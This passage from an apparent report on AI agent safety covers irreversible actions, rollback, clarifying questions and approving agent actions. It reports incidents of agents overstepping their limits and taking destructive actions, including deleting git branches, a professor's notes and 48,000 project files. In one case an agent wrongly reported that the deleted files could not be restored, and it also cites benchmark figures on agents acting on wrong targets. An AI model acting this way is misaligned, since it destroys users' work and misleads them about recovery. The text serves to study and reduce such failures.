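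Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools that agents can use. About 62% fell in the class for tools that change nothing. Of the other 203, they put 115, or 57%, in the most severe class. These grades are rough, though. When Sufi went through a sample again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed, only 75 of 148 matched the originals, and nearly all the rest were more severe. The two sets of ratings differed partly over who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might have seen the result, which depend on where an agent uses the tool. The counts also describe the tools available, not how often agents call them. (In the customer data described earlier, Claude judged only 0.8% of calls irreversible.)

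### Undoing can destroy later work

Even a complete backup may not restore things to how they should be. Suppose the agent overwrites a sales table at noon, a colleague enters ten new orders at two, and the manager notices the mistake at four. Restoring the morning's backup would undo the agent's error but also delete the ten orders.

Waghmare and Sufi used small text files to test whether an agent's edit could be reversed after another writer had changed the file. Putting back the saved copy restored the original text but erased the other writer's work. A merge, which compares the versions and reverses only the agent's edit, restored the original text and kept the other writer's work when the changes were in separate paragraphs. When the changes overlapped, the program left the decision to a person.

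A similar test with a database shows how easily such a loss could go unnoticed. An agent added a table, someone else put a row in it, and then the undo procedure removed the table and the row with it. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that compared the two states would have passed.

These few dozen tests on made-up files can't show how often the problem occurs, but they suggest another reason to worry about a long detection delay. The cost of undoing, *u* in the earlier formula for the loss from a misreading, can grow before anyone notices the misreading, even if the agent has finished.

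### Why it can pay to wait

If an action is hard to undo, an agent may do better to postpone it, even when acting at once looks worthwhile. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) shows this for an area of wilderness that a developer can build on now or later. Building on it destroys the wilderness permanently. If people will learn more about the wilderness's value in the meantime, waiting can be right even if building now has a positive expected benefit, because it keeps both options open.

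The manager's report is an example, with invented numbers. A correct report saves colleagues 100 minutes of work, and a wrong one wastes 200 minutes of their time, which nobody can recover. There is a 10% chance that the agent misread the quarter. The manager can check the draft in an hour, and the delay wastes 5 minutes of colleagues' time.

If the agent sends the report now, the expected saving is

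0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 200 = 70 minutes

If it waits, the manager catches any mistake, the agent fixes it, and the saving is

100 − 5 = 95 minutes

Sending at once has a positive expected value, so an agent that compared it only with doing nothing would send. But waiting is better by 25 minutes. The calculation compares only averages, so this result doesn't depend on a dislike of risk.

Now suppose the company could recall a wrong report before anyone used it, and the recall took 10 minutes. If the report was wrong, the saving would be 100 − 10 − 5 = 85 minutes, so sending at once would save 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 85 = 98.5 minutes on average. The agent should then send the report straight away, although it is as likely as before to have misread the request. Waiting would be better only if a recall took more than 45 minutes.

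Waiting helps only if someone learns something in the meantime. If the manager never opens the draft, colleagues get the same report an hour late, and the expected saving falls from 70 minutes to 65.

### Goal loss

*Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) mathematically defines the point at which an agent can no longer succeed. Wang notes that a wrong answer from an ordinary language model usually requires only one more query, whereas an agent changes its environment, and some of those changes may make the goal impossible to reach however many more queries the agent gets.

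Let *e* be the state of the environment, including its files, databases and permissions. *R*(*e*) is 1 if some finite series of actions leads from *e* to a state in which the goal is met, and 0 if none does. *Goal loss* occurs at step *t* if

*R*(*e*<sub>*t*−1</sub>) = 1 and *R*(*e*<sub>*t*</sub>) = 0

In other words, the agent could still have succeeded before the action and can't afterwards. If π<sub>*t*</sub> is the chance of goal loss at step *t*, given that it hasn't happened yet, the chance of getting through *H* steps without it is

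(1 − π<sub>1</sub>) × (1 − π<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 − π<sub>*H*</sub>)

If each action carries a constant 0.1% risk of goal loss, an agent avoids goal loss in about 95% of runs of 50 actions but only 61% of runs of 500. Over an unlimited run, any constant risk makes goal loss certain. An agent that works indefinitely can keep a fixed chance of success only if its risk per action shrinks fast enough for the sum of the risks to stay finite.

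Real risk probably varies from step to step, since reading a file carries almost none and emptying a folder may carry a lot. Wang's formula allows for this and doesn't require the steps to be independent.

Wang notes that an agent may be unable to tell whether a goal is still reachable. Misreading the request makes this worse, because the agent would be checking the wrong goal. An agent that wrongly assumes the manager wants calendar quarters would see emailing the July to September report as progress.

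Whether the email causes goal loss depends on the goal's wording. "Colleagues have the right figures by Friday" is still reachable afterwards, but "colleagues never see a wrong figure" isn't. The definition also leaves out the time and effort that recovery takes. If restoring a database takes a week, *R* is still 1, so goal loss identifies the worst cases but not slow or difficult recoveries.

### Branches deleted after a misread instruction

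Three incidents show how much the consequences of a deletion can depend on the circumstances. Each went wrong in a different way, and only one is clearly a misreading.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an internal log of agent misbehavior. In one case, an agent deleted remote git branches because it misinterpreted an instruction. Git is a version control system, and remote branches are stored on a server that a team shares. In an example adapted from the log, a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent lists the branches on the server, selects those that match a pattern and issues a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

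This counts as a misreading, though less clearly under Anthropic's categories. Anthropic calls the incident "overeager" behaviour, which it defines as understanding the goal but going beyond what the user would approve. Another example from the log is closer to simple ambiguity. A user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster and tried to delete the one with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

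Anthropic describes the branch deletion as irreversible, but that depends on whether any copies survived. A programmer who had recently downloaded a branch would still have its contents and could upload them again. If nobody had, and the server kept no backup, the work was lost. Anthropic doesn't say which happened.

### A professor's lecture notes

In November 2026, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to update the page numbers in an old set of lecture notes. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages* reports that Claude deleted Baude's current syllabus and a year of notes on constitutional law.

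The published accounts don't establish why the agent deleted the files. Cross (2026), in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*, points out that neither the model nor the software that gave it access to the files is public. The agent could have misread the request, run a faulty command or had access to more than it needed. It blamed its "own carelessness", which sounds like an execution error, but a language model can produce that apology whatever the cause.

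Baude found the agent's message after lunch. According to PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026), the agent wrote that the files could not be restored. But Baude recovered them from Dropbox, a file storage service that keeps earlier versions.

The agent may have been right that it could not recover the notes itself, but Baude still could. Whether this was goal loss in Wang's terms depends on whose actions count. A user who believes a message like the agent's might give up on files that are still recoverable.

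### 48,000 files behind directory links

The third incident, from September 2026, looks like an execution error. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post is no longer online, and nobody has independently confirmed the numbers.

According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), the developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, make and test its changes there, and leave the original alone. The first ten repair jobs went well. For the eleventh, the agent had to rebuild the copy.

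Antipov (2026), in *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, reports that the existing script could not update the copy in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first. The copy contained 614 Windows directory junctions, links that look like ordinary folders but lead to another place on the disk. The new script followed them into the original project and emptied the folders it found there. It deleted 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the old copy.

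From this account, the agent seems to have understood what the developer wanted. It was trying to delete the copy and leave the original alone, but it was wrong about what its script would do, so asking the developer to confirm the goal would have made no difference.

The agent noticed the mistake and told the developer to stop and read its message, but by then the script had finished. The delay was very short when measured in actions, since a single command did all the damage. But the script went through more than 450 files a second, so a person watching the screen could hardly have saved much.

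The developer had no up-to-date copy on another machine. The project's git history was in a folder inside the project, and the script reached that too. InternetUA reports that git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents.

### Making final actions reversible

Better understanding of the requests would probably have saved the remote branches, but not the 48,000 files. A way to undo the damage would have helped in both cases, so reversibility is a useful precaution when nobody knows which kind of mistake an agent will make.

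A backup has to be somewhere the agent can't change. Baude's Dropbox met this condition, but the history inside the developer's project folder didn't. Synchronising files with an online service isn't enough by itself, because the service may also copy the deletion. Baude needed the older versions that Dropbox had kept.

A *sandbox* limits which files and networks an agent's commands can reach. If the developer's agent had been able to write only inside the copy, its script would probably have failed at the first link. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in sandbox doesn't work on Windows without WSL2, which runs Linux inside Windows. Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but laborious, because users have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation.

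If the task is to change something outside the sandbox, the sandbox also only postpones the problem. The manager's agent can write its report in isolation, but it has to email the report to colleagues eventually. The sandbox still helps, because the user then has one place to look for mistakes instead of fifty.

A *dry run* shows what a command would do without doing it. Waghmare and Sufi tested two previews of file edits, and both left the original files unchanged. In the September incident, a preview would have listed 55,550 files for deletion, but someone would still have had to notice that this was too many. The links would also have made the original files look as if they were inside the copy, so someone glancing at the list might have missed the mistake.

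*Staged or delayed sending* keeps an action reversible for a while. Gmail, for example, lets users cancel an email for up to 30 seconds after they press send. That is enough time to catch a typing error, but too short for a manager who is in a meeting while an agent sends the emails. The delay has to be longer than the user takes to notice a misreading. An agent could save its emails as drafts and send them together at the end of the run, or after the user has looked at the report. The emails then go out later, and as the earlier example showed, the wait is worth it only if somebody checks the work before they are sent.

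Doing the steps in the right order is sometimes enough to keep a misunderstanding fixable. Zhai and colleagues recommend leaving irreversible steps until late in a task. The manager's agent has no reason to email anyone before the report is complete, and until then it can still revise the report if it discovers something relevant, such as the guide that prescribes fiscal quarters.

### What checkpoints leave out

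Coding tools offer *checkpoints*, saved states the user can return to. In supported chat sessions, Visual Studio Code creates one before it processes each request. Restoring a checkpoint returns the conversation and the affected workspace files to that point.

The official guide warns that restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services. A user should be able to recover a file from a checkpoint if the agent deleted it with the editor's own tools, but will need another copy if the agent deleted it with a terminal command. A separate button for undoing individual edits is similarly limited to edits made with the tracked editing tools. The guide describes checkpoints as temporary and tells users not to treat them as a replacement for git.

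Stopping an agent doesn't undo what it has already done. The guide therefore advises users to find out which actions have finished, and whether any affected something outside the workspace, before they restore a checkpoint. Restoring one brings back the old files and conversation, but if the agent updated a live database from the terminal, that update remains. Users who see the old files may assume that nothing else has changed, and the restored conversation no longer includes the request that led to the update.

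### Research on undoing agents' actions

Few research systems can undo what an agent has done. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep information over long periods, found that only 27 of 435 works included a way to roll back. Even fewer included a way to undo effects outside the agent, such as a payment or a deletion.

Existing systems for undoing agent actions mostly borrow from databases. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called STRATUS, which groups an agent's actions into limited batches and keeps a stack of executed actions so that a separate agent can reverse a bad batch. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) records each tool call and, after an error, looks for an action that would compensate for the call, such as cancelling a booking.

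If *RAC* finds no action that would undo a tool's effects, it assumes that the tool had none. This seems like the wrong default, because the tool may have had effects that cannot be undone. Waghmare and Sufi instead put unrecognised calls in the most severe class, which is safer but interrupts the user more often.

Zhai and colleagues built a system for users who change a request while the agent is working. It looks for the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and would be difficult or impossible to reverse. The system then undoes or compensates for everything from that action onwards, where it can, and continues with the new request. In 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the results were about as good as those from starting again, and the system threw away less than a tenth as much finished work.

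The rule may suit a change of mind better than a misreading. In the experiments, each change contradicted the first action the agent could only compensate for. The manager's agent went wrong much earlier, when it queried the database for July to September, but the rule skips queries because they change nothing. The system would go back to a later point, such as just before the email, leaving the wrong figures in the agent's history and the wrong report on the disk. The agent would then have to work out for itself that both needed replacing.

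## When an agent should ask before acting

Backups and unsent drafts limit the harm after an agent misreads a request. Asking a question first can prevent the misreading, but not every doubt is worth interrupting the user for.

### The asking threshold

A question is a precaution, so the earlier inequality applies and asking is worthwhile when *q* × *p* × *L* > *c*. Here *c* is the cost of the question, *L* is the loss from a misreading, and *p* is the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong. If the answer is sure to settle the matter, *q* is 1, and the agent should ask when

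*p* > *c* / *L*

In the chat version of the sales report, a misreading wastes about 1.5 minutes of the manager's time. Suppose the manager takes 1 minute to read and answer a clarifying question. Asking then saves time on average only if the chatbot is more than 67% likely to guess wrong. But "third quarter" has two plausible meanings, and a chatbot that picks the more likely one is wrong at most half the time. It should therefore reply without asking and give a table that shows the months.

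In the delegated version, the manager loses 30 minutes if the agent misreads the request. Asking also takes longer, say 5 minutes, because the manager has turned to other work and has to recall what the report was about, and the agent may sit idle until the manager answers. The threshold is 5/30, or 17%, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 83% sure which quarter the manager means.

Delegation lowers the risk of error at which an agent should ask, because the time lost to a wrong guess grows 20-fold while the time a question takes grows only fivefold. Delegation can also raise that threshold. If the manager is on a three-hour flight and colleagues need the report within the hour, waiting may lose more than the 30 minutes a wrong guess would, and the agent should then guess however unsure it is. If a wrong report would go to an investor and take ten hours to fix, a 5-minute question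 is worth asking at any risk above 1%.

A question delays an agent's work less if the agent doesn't stop for the answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) considers several tasks that share one person's attention, and points out that an agent can keep working while it waits. The manager's agent could write the chart code in the meantime. It could also search the shared drive before asking anything, which would leave the manager free to answer questions about other jobs.

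### Act, ask or do nothing

The rule is much older than today's agents. In 1999, Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* applied it to LookOut, a program that read the email a user had just opened and offered to add any meeting it mentioned to the calendar. A classifier trained on about 1,000 messages estimated the probability that the user wanted this help. LookOut could then do nothing, ask the user, or fill in the appointment without asking.

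If *g* is the probability that the user wants the help, the expected value of going ahead is

*g* × (value of wanted help) + (1 − *g*) × (value of unwanted help)

The formulas for asking and doing nothing have the same form as the one for acting. Plotted against *g*, all three are straight lines, and the best option at any value of *g* is the one with the highest line. The best option changes at two points where lines cross, and LookOut uses these as thresholds. It does nothing when *g* is below the lower threshold, asks when *g* is between the two, and acts when *g* is above the higher one.

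The sales report fits this scheme if *g* is the probability that the agent guesses the right quarter. A right guess loses no time, a wrong one loses 30 minutes, and a question takes 5 minutes either way. Guessing and asking lose the same amount of time on average when 30 × (1 − *g*) = 5, so *g* is about 83%, the same answer as before.

Horvitz also recommended "doing less" when the program was unsure. If LookOut couldn't work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and left the rest to the user. The manager's agent could similarly list monthly sales from July to October, so the manager could add up either quarter.

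*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) updates the calculation with a system called REVOIR, which uses a language model to estimate what the user might mean and how much an answer would improve the result. REVOIR acts without asking when its confidence is high enough or when the user could easily correct the result afterwards. On a benchmark called ADAPT, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6% better than a system that always asked.

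### How much a question recovers

The benefit of asking depends on whether agents ask about the right things and use the answers. Pu and colleagues tested this with their set of 285 requests, each missing one or two details. Each agent attempted every request with and without a tool for asking a simulated user who knew the missing details.

On MCP-Atlas, the benchmark of short jobs with software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 100% of the complete requests in at least one of three attempts. When details were missing, it succeeded on 47%. Letting it ask questions raised that to 78%, which recovered more than half of the loss.

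We can't infer much about ordinary requests from the size of the drop. Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 had already solved at least once, so its score on the complete requests had to be 100%. They also chose the incomplete requests so that agents had always failed on half of them without the missing detail. The recovery from 47% to 78% is more useful because it compares results on the same requests with and without questions.

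GPT-5.2 asked the most questions but often gained less from each one. On MCP-Atlas, both GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 32 percentage points from asking, although GPT-5.2 asked about twice as many questions per attempt. It also gained the least per question on the simulated office tasks. Asking often did help it on software repairs, where it asked in 81% of attempts and its score rose from 69% to 91%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing.

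Pu and colleagues also varied how Claude Sonnet 4.5's instructions described the user's availability. One version described a supervisor sitting with the agent and waiting for questions. Another described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. The gains in this table are in percentage points on a measure of partial progress, over 300 attempts.

| Description of the user | Questions asked | Gain from asking |
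|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting supervisor | 266 | 25.6 |

The agent asked less when the user was busy, as it should under the threshold, and it seems to have dropped the less useful questions first. The 124 questions it asked the executive added about 0.13 points each. The next 62 added about 0.11 each, and the last 80 only about 0.03. An agent that has already asked its best questions may gain very little from asking more.

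### Gaps that appear only during the work

Asking every question at the start, while the user is still at the keyboard, fails when the agent can't yet see what is unclear. The manager's agent might not realise that "third quarter" is ambiguous until it opens the sales database and finds two sets of quarter labels.

*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 tasks with gaps of this kind, half of them software repairs and half database queries. Each task has three to five gaps, which can be missing facts, ambiguous wording or contradictions. One database task is to count "quick pit stops", with no definition of "quick". A simulated colleague supplies the missing information only if the agent asks about one of the gaps.

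Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. If it had asked its questions before exploring, it would have missed most of the gaps.

The table shows the share of tasks each model solved at least once in three attempts, first with all the information and then with gaps in the information and a tool for asking about them. The last column shows the share of those gaps the model asked about.

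| Task and model | All information given | Had to ask | Gaps found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database, Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| Database, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% |
| Database, GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Software, Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Software, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% |
| Software, GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% |

The models' judgment was probably better than these pass rates suggest. Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that an agent had to resolve every gap to pass, and discarded tasks that models could often solve without asking. If the gaps are independent, an agent that notices each one 61% of the time will notice all four in a task only about 14% of the time. In ordinary work, a report with three of four details right may still be useful.

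The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models mostly acted on wrong beliefs without showing any doubt, so in terms of the rule, their estimate of *p* was too low. In 45% of one broad class of its failures, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck, then submitted an answer anyway. A better estimate of *p* wouldn't help in those cases, because the agent already had good reason to ask.

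Newer models do better. Scale Labs' leaderboard for the benchmark lists scores of about 80 for Muse Wonder 1.0, 67 for Muse Spark 1.3 and 65 for GPT-6 Astra. Whether these are pass rates or ratings of the questions, they are higher than any model's result on either measure in the original study.

### Do agents ask more when more is at stake?

Under the rule, an agent should ask at a lower level of doubt when a mistake would do more damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this in routine operations work, such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts.

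Researchers wrote requests for 69 tasks, each in 32 ways. The wording varied in how clearly it stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay on a contained system or spread through a shared one. Nothing else about the task changed. The agents ran without an approval step, and a program compared the system before and after to see whether they had changed anything they shouldn't have.

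Agents acted almost as often when the stakes were higher, in 64.0% of runs where a mistake would spread compared with 65.5% where it would stay contained. Claude Code, running the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, asked slightly more often when the stakes were high, in 47% of runs compared with 42%. Under the rule, the change should have been much larger, because a mistake on a shared production system can easily do a hundred times as much damage as one on a test system.

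Agents responded more to vague targets, but not enough. When the request named its target exactly, 68% of the runs in which agents acted were both correct and within bounds. When it used a phrase that fitted several candidates, such as "the old one", only 9% of such runs were correct and within bounds, and in 75% the agent acted on a wrong target. Across all wordings, agents overstepped in 56% to 68% of the runs in which they acted (27% to 46% of all runs), depending on the combination of model and software.

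These results come from a stress test in which most of the requests were deliberately vague and most of the models were small. In everyday use, a colleague's request would usually come with more context. The comparison between low and high stakes is more informative than the overall rates, because only the wording about the stakes changed.

### Does a tool for asking help?

The software around a model also affects how often it asks. In the same study, the model Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs inside OpenAI's Codex but in only 10.5% inside OpenCode, an alternative program, where it more often stopped after describing what it would do. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex has an explicit tool for asking the user, which makes a question an obvious next step. They recommend choosing software with such a tool.

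The explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it by adding or removing the tool, and the two programs differ in other ways. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked almost as often in OpenCode (38.3%) as in Claude Code (44.5%), but DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs in OpenCode. The model therefore seems to matter at least as much as the software.

The additional questions also didn't reduce overstepping. Codex-5.1-mini overstepped in about 32% of runs in OpenCode and 33% in Codex, while the share of runs in which it did the right thing and nothing more fell from 25% to 16%. It may have asked mainly when its actions would otherwise have been right or harmless. Runs that ended with a question weren't continued, so the results can't show how many would have succeeded after an answer.

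### Training models to ask

Ordinary training does little to encourage models to ask questions, because a lucky guess earns the same reward as a correct answer reached by asking. Several groups have tried to change the reward.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a method for training a model to answer questions about tables and text. Part of the reward depends on when the model asks for clarification. The model gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous question, and loses 0.3 for failing to ask about an ambiguous one or for asking about a clear one. The other part depends on how it asks. A separate, fixed model estimates the probability of the correct answer with and without the user's reply, and the reward is higher if the reply raised that probability.

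On questions about financial tables, the trained model asked for clarification on 87% of the ambiguous questions and 26% of the clear ones. Only about 16% of the questions in the collection were ambiguous. Out of 100 questions, the model would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so most of its requests would be unnecessary.

A user's reply can also be informative without helping the agent decide what to do. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent choosing between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking which airline the user prefers would reveal something about the user but couldn't affect the choice, while asking when the user has to arrive could settle it.

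CLEAT therefore rewards a question for how much it improves the result. During training, it takes a point partway through a task and runs the rest of the task several times. In some runs the agent first asks a particular question, and in others it proceeds as usual. The value of the question at that point is the difference in average success between the two sets of runs. A small additional model learns to predict this value and, at the end of training, prompts the agent to ask only when the predicted value is positive.

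With a small model, Qwen3-4B, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings. On travel planning, it scored 63.7%, compared with 50.5% for the best alternative and 26.7% for the untrained model. Training guided by a measure of information instead of a measure of success gave worse results in all six settings where Huang and colleagues compared the two.

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, show how much the quality of questions can matter. They added a second model that only asked questions during simulated customer service tasks. Before training, it intervened 4.2 times per task, and the success rate fell slightly, from 15.4% to 14.9%. After training on how much each reply revealed about the user's goal, it intervened 1.3 times per task, and the success rate rose to 17.8%. These differences are small for a test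 with 165 tasks.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a 32-billion-parameter model by rewarding questions about missing information and penalising irrelevant ones. The model got better at both asking questions and solving tasks. Training on database queries also helped with software repairs, and vice versa, which suggests that the model learned something general about noticing when information is missing.

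All of these methods used simulated users who knew the answers. Training an agent to ask a real person at the right moment is harder, because how disruptive a question is depends on what that person is doing.

### When the user doesn't know yet

The threshold was based on the assumption that the user's answer resolves the uncertainty. But users who discover what they want only when they see a draft can't answer reliably beforehand.

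In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied three junior researchers who used an AI research agent for two weeks. When a report fell short, the researchers rewrote their question and tried again. In 176 of 203 cases, the final question contained information that the first one lacked, most often about scope, such as a period or a population. The researchers may have known some of these details from the start and not thought to write them down. A question from the agent would have helped with those details, but not with details they recognised as important only after reading a report.

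If *q* is the chance that a question gets a useful answer, the agent should ask when the chance of a misreading is above *c* / (*q* × *L*). If the manager can give a reliable answer only half the time, this threshold rises from 17% to 33%. The agent can raise *q* by showing the manager a sample of the results. The manager may not know offhand whether the sales team reports by fiscal quarter, but could probably recognise the right table from its first three rows.

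### When the user stops answering

Another objection is that people ignore an agent that keeps asking. If the manager starts to answer "yes, fine" without reading, *q* is lower for every later question, including the important ones. The harm from a trivial question is then greater than the minute lost answering it.

Hardly any of the evidence directly tests whether people stop reading an agent's questions when it asks too many, because simulated users answer every question immediately and never get annoyed. The CIGAsk figures suggest that the worry is reasonable, since a user who finds most questions unnecessary has good reason to stop reading them.

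*Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) proposes giving agents a budget for interruptions. It distinguishes information already in the conversation, information the agent can find with its tools, and information only the user has. A question uses more of the budget if the agent could have avoided it or if it is unlikely to be useful. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) similarly trains assistants to stay within the effort users choose to spend.

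Agents could also save several questions and ask them together. If the manager spends most of the 5 minutes recalling the task, answering three questions in one message may take only a minute or two longer than answering one. But Pu and colleagues counted compound questions as a fault, and found them to be the most common problem with how agents asked. A numbered list of short questions would probably suit a busy person better than one long question or three interruptions.

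### Stating an assumption instead

An agent can also tell the user which interpretation it chose and carry on. This can make a misreading easier to notice, though it doesn't make one less likely.

Wen and colleagues tested how research agents respond to questions with missing details. They removed details from questions in three benchmarks and gave the questions to three agents, which searched the web and wrote long reports. Even when all the important details were removed, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification in only 13% to 18% of cases, and the other two agents did so in 2% or fewer. In most of the tests, the agents stated an assumption more often than they asked for clarification, but they usually answered as if nothing were missing.

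Reports on incomplete questions scored 26% to 65% lower than reports on the complete questions, but their citations were about as accurate. In one example, the full question was about using a drug to control bleeding after a tonsillectomy. Without the mention of tonsils, the agent wrote mostly about bleeding in the lungs, and the report's score halved. A reader who checked that report's sources would have found nothing wrong with them.

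In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more quality than reports in which the agent showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice a gap mainly when it is large. If so, the reports that stated an assumption would have been worse anyway, and the result may not be evidence against stating assumptions.

The scores also leave out the main benefit, which is that a first line revealing the mistake may save the user from reading 20 pages. They measure how well a report answers the original question, so a wrong report gets the same low score with or without that line.

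In the sales report example, the manager spent 15 of the 30 minutes reviewing a useless report, 5 restating the request and 10 getting colleagues to delete their copies. If the report had begun with "Covers July to September", the review would have taken perhaps one minute. If the agent had also left the report as a draft, there would have been no copies to delete.

| What the agent does if it doesn't ask | Loss from a misreading | Ask if the chance of a misreading is above |
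|---|---|---|
| Emails the report without stating the period | 30 minutes | 17% |
| Emails the report with the period in the first line | 16 minutes | 31% |
| Saves a draft with the period in the first line | 6 minutes | 83% |

With a labelled draft, the agent should almost never ask about the quarter, for the same reason as the chatbot, provided the manager doesn't mind waiting for a second version. If the manager is waiting for the report, the 20 minutes of discarded machine time also count, so the loss rises to 26 minutes and the threshold for asking drops back to 19%.

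An agent that doesn't notice an ambiguity can neither ask about it nor describe its choice as an assumption. But it can routinely label its work with the dates, data source and units it used. The manager could then spot a wrong quarter from the label "July to September", even if the agent had never considered any other quarter.

Stating an assumption doesn't help if the harm is done by the time the user reads it. Suppose an agent deletes a shared branch and then reports, "I assumed you meant the branches on the server." If nobody has a copy of the branch, it is lost despite the report, so even a small doubt justifies asking before deleting it.

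## Reviewing plans and approving actions

An agent asks a question only if it notices that it might be wrong, but reviewing its plans and actions can catch mistakes it hasn't noticed. In *plan review*, the user reads the agent's proposed plan and accepts or rejects it before the agent starts. In *action approval*, the user or an automatic check sees only a single action, just before it happens, and allows or blocks it.

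### What a plan shows and a command hides

Suppose the manager's agent begins by proposing this plan:

1. Pull sales for the calendar quarter, July to September.
2. Add up the totals and draw the charts.
3. Write the report and update the dashboard.
4. Email the report to the sales team.

The manager reads "calendar quarter", types "fiscal", and has lost a minute or two.

With action approval, the agent might first ask to run a database query for orders between two dates. The request shows the dates, but it leads the manager to consider whether the query is safe, and a query that only reads data looks harmless. Much later, the agent asks to email the third-quarter report to the sales team, which is what the manager wanted. Each action looks reasonable by itself, so the manager may approve them all and still end up with a wrong report.

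When a single command makes up most of the job, reviewing it can reveal that the agent misread the request. If a user asks an agent to clean up old branches, a request for approval to delete 14 branches from the team's server shows how the agent interpreted the task. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends previewing the plan to show the intended workflow, and confirming individual actions that are irreversible, ambiguous or unusual.

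A plan is also more informative if the agent explores before writing it. Anthropic says that in Claude Code's plan mode, the agent can read files and run commands to explore, but normally can't edit the user's code until the user approves the plan. Trinh and colleagues found that an agent noticed far more gaps in a request after exploring the database, so a plan written at that point is more likely to mention that the company uses two kinds of quarter.

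The two reviews also take different amounts of time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent has a 10% chance of misreading the request, and that the manager can catch 90% of misreadings by spending 2 minutes reading the plan. A misreading takes up 30 minutes of the manager's time, as before, so reading the plan saves 0.9 × 0.1 × 30 = 2.7 minutes on average, slightly more than the 2 minutes it takes. Approving 50 actions at 10 seconds each takes more than 8 minutes, and would save only 3 minutes on average even if it caught every misreading.

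Approving only the email takes 10 seconds. If the approval prompt reads "Send report covering July to September", the user may notice the mistake as readily as they would in the plan, but by then the agent has done the work.

### Rejected plans and rejected prompts

Users seem to treat plans and permission prompts differently. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes the 3% figure as a sign that many people click "approve" out of habit.

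The gap is less striking than it looks, because a task usually has one plan but may have dozens of approval prompts. If a user has a 3% chance of rejecting each prompt, 16 prompts give about a 39% chance of at least one rejection. Even a careful user would approve nearly every command if nearly all of them were harmless. A user might also reject a plan when the agent has understood the request. Claude Code's option for rejecting a plan is "No, keep planning", which a user might choose to add a new requirement or ask for a different method.

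An experiment in the same post is better evidence that people stop paying attention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company to work on code in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which did nothing if approved. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of them. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check did equally well throughout.

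Adding the testers to the check would hardly have helped. They stopped only 6 of the 116 commands that the check let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product in a post that announced the product as the new default. The testers were also not working on their own projects, and a developer might look harder at a command that could delete their own company's data. The post doesn't say how many harmless commands the check would have blocked in the same sessions, which matters because a check that blocks everything would score 100%. (An earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.)

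The experiment is good evidence that people read prompts less carefully as a session goes on, but its main limitation here is that it doesn't measure how many misreadings they catch. A tester could recognise the planted command as dangerous without knowing what anybody wanted, whereas a query for July to September is wrong only because the manager meant a different period.

Anthropic found that among real sessions its safety systems had flagged for review, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. But a model graded the harm, and the two groups may have differed in their users and tasks, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

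Users start a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions in a mode that skips approval prompts, so action approval can't catch mistakes of any kind in those sessions.

### Can an automatic check notice a misreading?

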